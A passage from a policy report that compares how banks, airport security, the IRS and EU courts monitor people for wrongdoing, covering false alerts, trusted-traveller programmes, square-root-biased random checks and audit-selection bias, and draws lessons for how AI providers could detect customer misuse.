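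There also seems to be no official rate of false alerts, because banks do not send FinCEN the alerts they clear. Court told Congress that better technology would reduce false positives and that most filings are of limited value to law enforcement, but he gave no figure for either, and the banks he represents would save money under looser rules. Treasury under secretary John Hurley has similarly complained that useless reports often overwhelm investigators, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025). His complaint is somewhat better evidence because the Treasury receives the reports, although he was also arguing for his department's reforms.

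A high rate of false alerts would not be surprising, because launderers are rare among bank customers, just as malicious users are rare among an AI provider's customers. Banks also have good reason to report doubtful cases. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties on three institutions, including TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS's brokerage arm $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. An unnecessary report only means extra paperwork for the bank, and US law protects the bank if the customer sues.

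### Closing accounts by category

A higher risk rating also makes a customer more expensive to serve. If the bank earns $500 a year from the importer and spends $1,500 on enhanced checks, it loses $1,000 a year. The same is true of similar businesses, so the bank can save money by refusing small importers as a group, even if it believes nearly all of them are honest.

Court described something close to this. He said that banks classify everyday customers as high risk because examiners second-guess reasonable decisions, and that compliance burdens and the danger of enforcement then generally make it infeasible to keep those customers. His institute wants examiners to demand less documentation for lower-risk activity, and he gave no number of closures. But he was admitting that banks drop customers they have no particular reason to suspect, which reflects poorly on his institute's members.

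Critics call the practice de-risking. It most affects customers whose accounts bring in little money and whose businesses look risky on paper. In 2023 the Treasury named small money-transfer firms and charities working in high-risk countries among those affected. Migrants who send wages home and people who depend on such charities can also be harmed, even if they never had an account at the bank.

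Some customers in risky categories keep their bank accounts. Cannabis remains illegal under federal law, so banks must file suspicious activity reports even on cannabis businesses that comply with state law. By the end of 2024, 816 banks and 182 credit unions had filed such reports, according to *FinCEN Reveals Steady Banking Access for Cannabis Businesses Despite Persistent Federal Barriers* (2025), an article on the trade site Highly Capitalized. These figures don't show how many businesses failed to find a bank, but they suggest that banks can accept customers who always trigger reports, as long as the banks know what the regulator expects. For cannabis, they have known since FinCEN issued guidance in 2014.

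After complaints about closures and an executive order of August 2025, three US agencies adopted rules that stop the agencies from pressing banks to drop customers over political or religious views, or solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular. National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* notes that banks may still close accounts over legitimate concerns about fraud, money laundering or risk, so the rules would do little for the importer.

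FinCEN's other response deals more directly with banks' fear of examiners. Under its *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), which covers anti-money-laundering and counter-terrorist-financing work, a bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. The rule would also direct banks to shift attention from lower-risk to higher-risk customers, whereas a 2024 version asked them only to consider both kinds of risk. Commenters feared that examiners could still punish a bank for giving low-risk customers less attention, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the changes as proposals.

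The proposal should make low-risk customers cheaper to serve. It may help customers already rated high-risk less, because it directs even more checks and costs towards them. Less fear of penalties among banks might partly offset this.

### What an AI provider can take from banking

AI providers could use expected activity most easily with business customers. If the tile importer uses a model to answer builders' questions and requests about network scanning start arriving under its API key, a provider that knew the declared purpose would have a strong sign that the key was stolen. Software could compare requests with the declared purpose without staff reading them. Anthropic's verified-access programme already asks security professionals to describe their work. The method would work badly for individuals, because one person may use the same chatbot for tax questions and bedtime stories.

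Providers could also follow banks in asking customers to explain suspicious activity before closing their accounts. A security firm might then keep its account by showing that its client had permitted a test. FinCEN lets banks disclose the facts behind a suspicious activity report but not whether they filed one. Providers could likewise tell a banned user which conversations broke the rules without revealing whether they had contacted the police.

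Vetting a two-person security firm costs an AI provider about as much as vetting a larger one, but the small firm brings in much less revenue. A provider that rates customers by risk could therefore end up turning away small customers as a class without having decided that they are dangerous.

AI companies have no general counterpart to FinCEN, the shared body that banks report to. In the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's awards in fiscal 2025, investigators reviewed 16,172 filings, or about 440 per case. These were showcase prosecutions, but they illustrate how much an investigator can gather from many institutions. More than 7,200 institutions have also registered to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism directly with one another. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified what banks can share to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time,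 Fincen says*). An attacker who divides a job between Claude and ChatGPT leaves part of the record with each company, and no official body collects both parts, except for reports of child sexual abuse material.

Pooling reports also spreads mistakes. Officials searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. The importer cannot see or correct a report about itself, and may not learn that one exists. A similar database for AI would hold people's own words as well as the dates and amounts of their activity.

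AI providers also have no general legal duty to report suspicious customers, as banks do. OpenAI therefore chose its own threshold for reporting threats of violence and later loosened it. A legal duty could set the same threshold for every provider and, if it copied banking law, protect those that report in good faith from being sued. But if the law penalized providers only for missing a case, they would have the same reason as banks to report every doubtful one.

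## Airports: trusted travellers, watched travellers and random checks

Airport checkpoint staff have a few minutes with each passenger, whereas a bank can watch an account for months before deciding whether to report the customer. Most decisions about passengers therefore have to be made before they arrive. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), makes these decisions. TSA vets some travellers in advance and searches them less. It checks every traveller against lists of suspected terrorists. Until 2025 it also sent officers to observe selected passengers during their flights.

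### PreCheck: a background check in return for a lighter search

Members of TSA PreCheck keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on at the checkpoint and leave laptops and small containers of liquid in their bags. US citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents can apply. Applicants give their personal details, usually online, then visit an enrolment centre to show identity documents and give fingerprints. The FBI uses the prints to look for a criminal record, and TSA searches immigration, regulatory and intelligence databases. TSA also asks about convictions and any official finding that mental illness makes the applicant dangerous, according to its *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing on the programme's paperwork.

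PolicyRisk's *TSA PreCheck Application Gets a Minor Facelift* reports a fee of about $80 for a membership that lasts up to five years. TSA estimates that the usual way of enrolling takes 57 minutes, including 40 minutes of travel to and from an enrolment centre. Most members can renew online in under two minutes.

Travellers who opt in to PreCheck accept a government background check in exchange for lighter screening at the airport. The FBI may keep members' fingerprints and compare them with new records until the membership expires, so vetting can catch some problems that arise after enrolment. TSA also selects some members at random for enhanced screening, so membership never guarantees a lighter search.

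TSA does limited harm when it wrongly refuses an applicant, because that person can still use the ordinary lane. A security researcher whom OpenAI turns down for Daybreak, however, may be unable to finish a job.

TSA (2020) defended PreCheck when it reached 10 million members. David Pekoske, then TSA's administrator, said that the more people enrolled, the more TSA could "focus resources on individuals who more likely pose a risk". Membership has since passed 20 million, according to TSA, which expects 5 million enrolments and renewals in fiscal 2026 and 7.4 million in fiscal 2028. Members of the armed forces, federal judges and some officials with security clearances also get the lighter search without this application. Ontario International Airport (2026) in California reports that the share of its departing passengers who use PreCheck has risen from 13% to 26% in two years.

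Pekoske's argument works only if PreCheck members are less dangerous than other passengers and TSA uses the time it saves to screen more dangerous ones. Both are plausible, but the published results mostly cover waiting times. TSA aims for waits of under 10 minutes in PreCheck lanes and under 30 in standard ones, and the Ontario airport reports that about 99% of members nationwide wait 10 minutes or less. There seems to be no public comparison of how many dangerous items each kind of lane misses. In 2014 GAO reviewed Managed Inclusion, a TSA programme that gave faster screening to people who had not enrolled in PreCheck. GAO urged TSA to design its planned security tests soundly, because TSA had struggled with basics such as sample size and random selection when it tested other programmes.

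Ordinary screening also has gaps. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that undercover testers from the DHS inspector general's office had found serious weaknesses at checkpoints. They questioned whether the scanners were capable enough for a 2025 decision to let passengers in every lane keep their shoes on. DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them leaders of TSA, the agency responsible for fixing the problem. After nearly five months, TSA had not given the formal response required within 90 days.

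### Secure Flight: every passenger against the lists

Since 2009 TSA has run Secure Flight, which compares each airline passenger's details with parts of the government's terrorist watch list. The list has more than a million people on it, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. An FBI-run centre maintains the list. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how the parts of the list affect US citizens, nationals and permanent residents who fly.

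| Part of the list | Who is on it | Effect on air travel |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly | People reasonably suspected of terrorism who also pose a threat of attacking aircraft or US territory, or of other violence they are capable of | They cannot board |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee | Other people reasonably suspected of terrorism; the Selectee list has further criteria, which are secret | Enhanced screening, and sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
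| Exceptions | People connected to a suspect who do not meet the standard themselves | They may be refused PreCheck |

Matching names against lists cannot catch people whom nobody has listed. An attempted attack on a flight bound for the United States in December 2009 also exposed gaps in how agencies used the lists. TSA responded by writing rules to identify other high-risk passengers, and then added a low-risk category for PreCheck. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) explains that the system labels each passenger as high, low or unknown risk. Some passengers can get the low-risk label for a single flight, based on a score calculated from their travel data.

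This system monitors every passenger at the first layer, and it can fail in two places. The software may match the wrong person or miss someone on a list, and checkpoint staff may not carry out the screening that the label requires. GAO found that staff made such screening errors between May 2012 and February 2014, and that TSA had no process for finding out why. TSA also did not measure how often the software missed people on the lists.

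TSA then traced some of the checkpoint errors to inattentive staff and issued new procedures, and the number of errors fell between August 2015 and May 2016. By 2018 it also had test data to check whether a change to the software makes it miss listed people. No actual error rate appears to be public, but even a very low one would matter because so many people fly. TSA expected more than 3 million passengers on the Sunday after Thanksgiving in 2026, according to Newsroom America. If Secure Flight wrongly matched one passenger in 100,000, it would single out about 30 innocent people that day.

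Travellers who think they have been wrongly delayed, searched or kept off a flight can complain to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. GAO counted roughly 20,000 complaints from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 involved the watch list. Many of the others came from people whom TSA had picked at random.

Of the 289, the government left 171 on the list unchanged, removed 88 and moved nine to a less restrictive part of it. The remaining 21 had never been on the list but had been mistaken for someone who was. About 41% of these complaints led to a change or revealed a mistake, but this is not the list's error rate. Some of the 88 may have met the standard when an agency first listed them and stopped meeting it later, and people with a good case are more likely to complain.

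Many people with a good case may never complain, because the government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the list. It does this for much the same reason that banks' suspicious activity reports are kept secret. US citizens and residents denied boarding because of the No Fly List, however, can ask for confirmation that they are on it and, where possible, the reasons, and then submit evidence. Nine people asked during the period GAO studied. The government moved one from the No Fly List to a lower part of the watch list, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended.

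Secure Flight has a good way to stop a mistake from recurring. TSA adds a wrongly matched traveller to a Cleared List, and DHS may issue a seven-digit number that the traveller enters when booking. AI providers could do something similar for people such as the disease modeller whose sessions with Claude Fable 5 kept falling back to a weaker model. After a reviewer confirms that someone's work is harmless, the classifier could take that into account.

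### Quiet Skies: watching people in the air

Under Quiet Skies, TSA analysts wrote rules based on intelligence, and a traveller who matched one could get enhanced screening on later domestic and outbound flights. The Washington Times (2025) reported that TSA also assigned federal air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, to watch these passengers as they travelled.

Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, ended the programme on June 5, 2025. She said it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attacks. She also called it a "political rolodex" that the Biden administration had used to target its opponents and benefit its friends. Fox News, citing DHS, reported that the programme kept a list of exempt people as well as a watch list. Republicans in Congress agreed with Noem. The House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote that DHS's evidence confirmed the committee's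 concerns about politicisation, and Senator Rand Paul (2025) told a hearing in September that members of Congress and decorated soldiers were among those under surveillance.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said Noem was lying about the programme's past (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). Mark Green, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the closure of Quiet Skies but accepted that it was meant to reduce threats to aviation (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairman Green Applauds Secretary Noem’s Move to Dismantle Quiet Skies Program*, 2025).

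A rule based on travel patterns could have picked out the politicians among the watched passengers by accident, or an official with a grudge could have chosen them deliberately. Telling these cases apart would require disclosing the rules and the reasons for each exemption, at least to an outside reviewer. While the criteria are secret, an accusation of favouritism is very hard to prove or refute.

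Noem's point about attacks is weaker than it sounds. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that a useful programme could run for years without stopping one, and a deterred attacker would leave no record. However, TSA could not show that it was deterring anyone. GAO (2017) reported that the whole air marshal service cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015 and that TSA had no information on whether the service discouraged attacks.

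TSA could have learned more from searches it was already carrying out. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined Quiet Skies together with Silent Partner, the larger set of rules to which it belonged. TSA's only measure of effectiveness was the number of Quiet Skies passengers who later joined the terrorist watch list, which left out 93% of the rules. The measure was also poor because officials who know that a rule has flagged someone may look harder for reasons to list them. TSA told the auditors that effectiveness was difficult to measure. HSToday noted that TSA already held data on what enhanced screening of these passengers had found, and that US border officials regularly review the results of their own searches. TSA could have used its data to identify rules whose matches never turned up anything and consider deleting them, without waiting for an attack.

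Passengers had little chance of getting a mistake corrected. The redress programme deals with delays, refusals and extra searches, which travellers notice, but a passenger whom an air marshal had quietly observed might not know there was anything to complain about.

### How to divide a fixed number of checks

All three programmes concentrate attention on the people who seem most dangerous. How far to concentrate it is partly a mathematical question. William Press, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Texas, wrote *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) in response to the dispute over screening people by ethnicity or nationality. He asked whether such profiling would be efficient even if the risk estimates behind it were exactly right.

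Suppose one person in a group is an offender, and person *i* is that offender with probability *p*ᵢ. For each check, the agency draws someone at random, and the chance of drawing person *i* is *q*ᵢ. If person *i* is the offender, the agency needs 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average to find them, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a four on a die. The agency does not know who the offender is, so it has to average over everyone, giving each person the weight *p*ᵢ:

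expected number of checks = *p*₁/*q*₁ + *p*₂/*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*q*ₙ

If the agency checks everyone equally, each *q* is 1/*n* and the sum is *n*. If it checks people in proportion to suspicion, *q* equals *p*, every term is 1, and the sum is again *n*. Checking in proportion to suspicion is therefore no better than checking everyone equally, even if the agency knows each person's risk exactly.

A small increase in *q*ᵢ shortens the search at a rate of *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ². If this rate is higher for one person than for another, the agency can shorten the search by shifting checking effort from the second to the first. The search is therefore shortest when the rate is the same for everyone, which happens when each *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*. The expected number of checks is then the square of the sum of the square roots of all the *p* values. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*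 derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint.

If ten people in a group of 1,000 carry half the suspicion and the other 990 share the rest equally, each of the ten is the offender with probability 0.05 and each of the others with probability about 0.0005. The square roots of these probabilities are about 0.224 and 0.0225. They add up to 2.24 for the ten and 22.25 for the 990, or about 24.5 in total, and 24.5 squared is about 600. If checks are allocated in proportion to the square roots, the ten receive 2.24/24.5 of them, or 9%.

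| Division of checks | Share spent on the ten | Average checks if the offender is one of the ten | Average checks if the offender is one of the 990 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to suspicion | 50% | 20 | 1,980 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to its square root | 9% | 110 | 1,090 | 600 |

Each of the ten is 99 times as suspect as each of the others, but the best rule checks them only about ten times as often. Checking people in proportion to suspicion finds an offender among the ten very quickly, but wastes effort in the half of cases where the offender is someone else. *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (Schneier on Security, 2009) quotes Press as saying that this strategy "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals" who happen to score high.

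The square-root rule also burdens those individuals much less. During an average search, proportional checking examines each of the ten 50 times and each of the 990 about 0.5 times. Square-root checking examines each of the ten between five and six times and each of the 990 about 0.55 times. Nearly all of the saving comes from fewer repeat checks on the ten.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes a single offender. Graduate Descent extends the rule unchanged to several targets, which is right if the aim is to shorten the average time to reach each of them. If the aim is to catch any one of them as soon as possible, concentrating the checks more can work better.

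The square-root rule also assumes that the agency has no memory of past checks. An agency that kept a list and checked each person once, starting with the most suspect, would need about 256 checks on average in the example. Press calls this the authoritarian strategy, and in many of the cases he examined it needs about half as many checks as the square-root rule. An AI provider can keep such a list more easily than an airport can. But one check is enough only if the offence has already happened. A traveller may bring a weapon on the next trip, and a thief may steal a customer's API key the day after a reviewer clears the account.

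Another assumption is that a check always recognises the offender, which the undercover tests at US airports contradict. If every check works only half the time, all the averages double and the best division stays the same. If some offenders are harder to recognise than others, *q* should be proportional to the square root of *p*/*d*, where *d* is the chance that a check recognises the offender. Among people with the same *p*, those whose offences are harder to recognise should therefore get more checks.

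Finally, the probabilities have to be accurate, and Scientific American's *Face Value* points out that accurate ones are hard to get. If the ten in the example were no more dangerous than anyone else, equal checks would still need 1,000 on average, square-root checks about 1,080 and proportional checks about 1,960. An agency that doubts its own risk scores therefore has a second reason to prefer the square root. This applies especially to race and religion, where the link to risk is most disputed and mistakes affect whole communities. TSA says it does not profile by ethnicity or religion, but plaintiffs have sued it, alleging that it does.

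Press's average counts checks until the offender is found, but an agency that has to stop after a set number of checks would care about its chance of success by then. With 1,000 checks in the example, square-root checks find the offender 80% of the time, proportional checks 70% and equal checks 63%. With only 100 checks, proportional checks do best, succeeding 52% of the time, against 34% for square-root checks and 10% for equal ones. A small review team facing an urgent threat should therefore rely more heavily on suspicion than it would under the square-root rule. The rule suits a search with no fixed limit, which is closer to the position of an AI provider monitoring misuse all year.

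### Why nobody should be certain of escaping a check

In Press's formula, *q*ᵢ is zero if the agency never checks person *i*. If there is any chance that person *i* is the offender, the expected number of checks is then infinite, because the search would never end if they were. The formula therefore allows a very low rate of checks for trusted people, but not a complete exemption.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but people respond to how they are checked. If a selection rule is predictable, the people it targets can learn it. Random checks make that knowledge less useful because everyone still has some chance of being searched. This is a good reason for TSA to keep searching a few PreCheck members at random, even though each one has passed a background check and most of the searches will find nothing. Random checks can also measure what targeted checks miss, and tax authorities use them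 for this purpose.

Most AI companies do almost no random checking of customers with zero data retention (ZDR) beyond the real-time classifiers. OpenAI's Private Retention, which samples for automated review, is a partial exception. A random sample could be small and read by software, but it should take related requests from one account over several days instead of scattered single ones. The customer would lose some privacy, though much less than under Anthropic's 30-day rule.

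## Tax audits: random checks beside targeted ones

Airports and banks don't publish good estimates of how many offenders they miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some people at random as well as those it suspects, so it can estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

In an audit, the IRS asks a taxpayer to show that a tax return is correct. *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026) reports that the IRS audited only 0.3% of returns filed for tax year 2021. Most audits are operational, meaning that they aim to collect unpaid tax. The IRS selects returns for these audits in several ways, including simple rules, manual review and computer scores, and keeps the details secret so that people cannot learn to avoid selection. One score, the Discriminant Function, estimates how likely an audit is to lead to a significant correction, and the IRS is more likely to audit returns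 with higher scores.

The IRS also runs the National Research Program, which sorts returns into groups by income, tax credits and other features and draws some from each group at random. Examiners check each sampled return almost line by line, whereas an operational audit usually covers a few issues. The IRS knows how many returns each group contains, so it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

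Random audits supply most of the evidence on the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. They also supply the training data for the Discriminant Function score. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that, for misreported individual income, the IRS uses operational audits for neither purpose. The score is therefore trained on people chosen at random rather than because they looked suspicious.

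### Estimating the cheats nobody flagged

Suppose the IRS receives 100,000 returns, audits the 1,000 with the highest risk scores, and finds 200 cheats, or one in five. It would get the same result whether the other 99,000 returns included no cheats or 5,000, so studying the audited returns can't show how many cheats it missed.

The IRS then audits 2,000 of the remaining 99,000 at random and finds four cheats, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the targeted audits would have missed about 198 cheats among the 99,000. The total would be about 398, of whom the targeted audits caught 200, or about half.

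The random audits found only four cheats, and another random sample could easily have found two or seven. The 95% range for the missed cheats is roughly 54 to 507, so the targeted audits may have caught anywhere from 28% to 79% of all the cheats. If the IRS audited 20,000 people at random and found 40 cheats, the range would narrow to about 140 to 270, but the IRS would be doing 20 random audits for every targeted one. Even if a random sample of 2,000 contained no cheats, the targeted audits could still have missed nearly 150.

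The cheats found in a random sample also show which kinds of return the score rates too low. Four cheats would be too few to correct the score, so the IRS needs thousands of random audits, repeated as tax laws and habits change.

Auditors miss some of the wrong returns they examine. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS adjusts for this statistically, which raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Nearly half of the higher figure is therefore an estimate of what examiners missed. If auditors in the example recognised only half the cheats they examined, there would be about 796 cheats in all, and the targeted audits would have caught a quarter of them.

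The gap may be widest for the rich. The IRS gave the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million to its specialists in wealthy taxpayers and to the examiners who normally do random audits. The two groups generally identified different possible problems. The figures also include honest mistakes, which the IRS cannot clearly separate from cheating.

### A shrinking sample

GAO lists the number of returns in the research programme for each tax year.

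| Tax year | Approximate sample | How the IRS chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | Random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Limited to cases needed for estimates of improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | Random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Random, within groups formed by AI models |
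| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 as in 2020, and 2,500 chosen for a likely large correction |

The IRS blamed the reduction in 2016 on declining resources. Only 1,500 returns in the 2021 sample were selected in a way that gave every taxpayer a chance of being chosen, so the sample is less random than its size suggests. Cutting the sample from 14,200 returns to 1,500 would make the margin of error about three times as wide if nothing else changed. Using AI models to choose returns that would provide new information may recover some of the lost precision, but IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would still make the tax gap estimate less certain.

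There seems to be no official figure for the programme's cost. Most of it is probably lost revenue, because an examiner who spends days on a randomly chosen return could otherwise work on one likely to bring in money. Random audits also burden honest taxpayers. In the example above, they covered 1,996 honest people and found four cheats, or 499 honest people for each cheat, compared with four for each cheat in the targeted audits.

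People audited at random may have to hire a tax adviser, search for old documents and live with the worry. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, calls them "guinea pigs". In *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), it asks Congress to pay those whose audits find nothing wrong. It also suggests waiving any extra tax and penalties unless the audit uncovers fraud, partly because people might then be more open with auditors.

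In 1995, Congress considered but did not adopt a similar idea, a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people in an earlier programme of random audits. The IRS stopped those audits under political pressure to spare honest taxpayers, and without new data it could not update its selection formulas. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks that, as a result, more honest people probably faced pointless targeted audits and audit revenue fell.

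### After the staff cuts

The IRS lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that 17,517 of these staff remained in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year. According to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration thinks the full revenue loss could be larger, because audits are mainly meant to encourage people to pay without being audited. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, says technology is helping the agency target its audits more efficiently.

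The effect on random audits is less clear. *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reports that the division whose examiners carry them out started no new audits from March to September 2025, but TIGTA's account of the pause does not discuss the research programme separately. The programme still exists, since IRS (2026) instructions for some of its staff took effect on August 20 under the name of its current chief. But GAO found that in May 2025 the IRS had paused work on a process for validating the AI models that choose the sample.

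Published estimates are also getting old. The latest projection is $696 billion in unpaid tax for 2022, and its figures for individual income rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for later filing patterns. Barry Johnson, a former chief data officer of the IRS, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in autumn 2025 was still delayed after hearings in 2026 at which Bisignano questioned how useful the estimates were. If taxpayers are cheating more because they expect fewer audits, the current figures cannot show it.

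Better targeting makes random audits more important. A new AI system might find more unpaid tax per audit but still miss a kind of evasion that the IRS has never examined, and the revenue figures would not show the gap.

### Who gets audited

Random audits also helped researchers find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; first released January 2023) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. About 2% of that year's audited returns came from the random-audit research programme.

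The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Because errors in these estimates could distort the result, they calculated lower and upper bounds for the disparity and tested their assumptions on people whose race appeared in other government records.

They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which helps workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited, so Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit does not fully explain the disparity.

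Selection for these audits is largely automated and does not use race. Black claimants did not owe more than other claimants, and when the researchers sorted claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants had a higher audit rate in every group.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing claimants. The simulation chose Black claimants more often than others when it targeted wrongly claimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for these audits does, but less often when it targeted the largest total of unpaid tax. The claimants who hid the most money had business income but reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on which children they could claim.

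The researchers attribute much of the disparity to the IRS's decision to pursue wrongly claimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. Weak data probably added to it. For example, the IRS has more trouble confirming a child's parents when their Social Security numbers are missing, and Black and Hispanic fathers' numbers are missing more often. Audits aimed at total unpaid tax would find more of it, but each would cost more, because checking a business's accounts takes longer than asking for proof that a child lives at home.

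The IRS accepted the main finding. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that early internal research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September, in *Prepared Remarks* (Werfel, 2023), he promised to cut audits of the credit substantially, update the risk score and test two other ways of selecting claimants for audit.

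The IRS cut its Earned Income Tax Credit audits, but TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to define measures and monitor the results each year, but does not appear to have published results from either test. With fewer audits, fewer Black claimants are audited, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates could remain the same.

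The researchers' analysis is also becoming harder to repeat. The random sample used to include more than 2,500 claimants of the credit a year and now includes fewer than 500, so the margin of error for this group is at least twice as wide.

### How flagged cases protect a bias

Elzayn and colleagues traced the disparity mainly to the choice of target, not to a score that had learned from its own past selections. But records of flagged cases would have hidden the problem. An audit by letter about a claimed child does not check for hidden business income, so the files would have contained many wrongly claimed children and few undeclared profits, and an official reading them would have concluded that the IRS was looking for the right thing.

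A system that learns from its own selections can preserve a bias indefinitely. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each contain 200 cheats. For some old reason, the agency audits 400 people in group A and 100 in group B. One audit in ten finds a cheat in each group, so the agency finds 40 cheats in A and ten in B. If it divides next year's 500 audits in proportion to those counts, A gets 400 again.

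Every year, the agency audits 360 honest people in A and only 90 in B. This division of audits looks fair because the success rates are equal. If the agency audited 1,000 people in each group at random, it would find about 20 cheats in each and learn that the groups were equally honest.

AI providers face the same problem if they improve a classifier using only the conversations it has flagged. Reviewers can correct its false positives, but they never see the misuse it lets through. A classifier that works badly in Swahili would produce few correct flags in that language, and the provider might infer that Swahili speakers rarely misuse the model.

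### What a random sample of conversations would cost

Tax evasion is common enough that auditors can find some in a sample of a few thousand. Serious misuse of AI may be much rarer. In the example at the start of this report, ten of the 989,911 users the classifier left unflagged were malicious, or about one in 99,000. A random sample of 2,000 of these users would have a 2% chance of including any of the ten. To expect to find four, staff would have to examine about 396,000 people.

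Random review is therefore a poor way to count rare dangers such as work on biological weapons, but it could measure more common violations, such as fraud, with much less intrusion on privacy. A tax audit takes time and money, but the taxpayer knows about it and can answer questions. A user whose conversation is reviewed loses no time but may never find out, and the reviewer may read about an illness or a failing marriage. Asking for volunteers would respect privacy better but bias the estimate, because people who misuse the model would be the least likely to agree.

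Henderson and colleagues tested a method that selects tax returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher chance of selection. It then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. In AI monitoring, a violation found in a conversation that had a one-in-50 chance of selection would count as 50. On past IRS data, the method found about as much unpaid tax as the alternatives and still gave an unbiased, though less precise, estimate for the whole population. Methods that simply chose the riskiest returns gave badly biased estimates, and even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

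A provider could similarly sample heavily from conversations that fell just short of a flag and lightly from the rest. If software screened the sample before staff saw it, that software would need to recognise misuse that the original classifier missed, or the provider would underestimate misuse. The sample would also leave out customers with zero data retention (ZDR) unless the software examined their text before deletion or in the customers' own storage.

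No AI provider appears to publish an estimate of missed misuse based on a random sample. Anthropic's bans and successful appeals, and OpenAI's referrals to police, all start with accounts or conversations that a person or system has already flagged. A provider could publish its sample size, the number of violations found and the estimated range of missed misuse without revealing users' conversations. It might hesitate because a low detection rate would embarrass it and encourage attackers.

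## European law on monitoring everyone's communications

The IRS needs only a few thousand random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, but European police forces have asked for much more than a sample. Many governments have made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications in case an investigator later needs some of them. Since 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has overturned or narrowed several of these laws. Its rulings set out when a state may have everyone monitored and when it must choose whom to monitor.

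The records in these cases are traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what anyone said. The Court tests the laws against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life, communications and personal data and allows only necessary and proportionate limits.

### Four rulings on everyone's records

In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that made providers keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years, for use against serious crime. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws implementing it. In its Digital Rights Ireland judgment (2014), the Court annulled the directive as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules*). The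 Court reasoned that such records, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about someone's habits, movements and friendships. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to any crime, and did not clearly limit who could look at the data.

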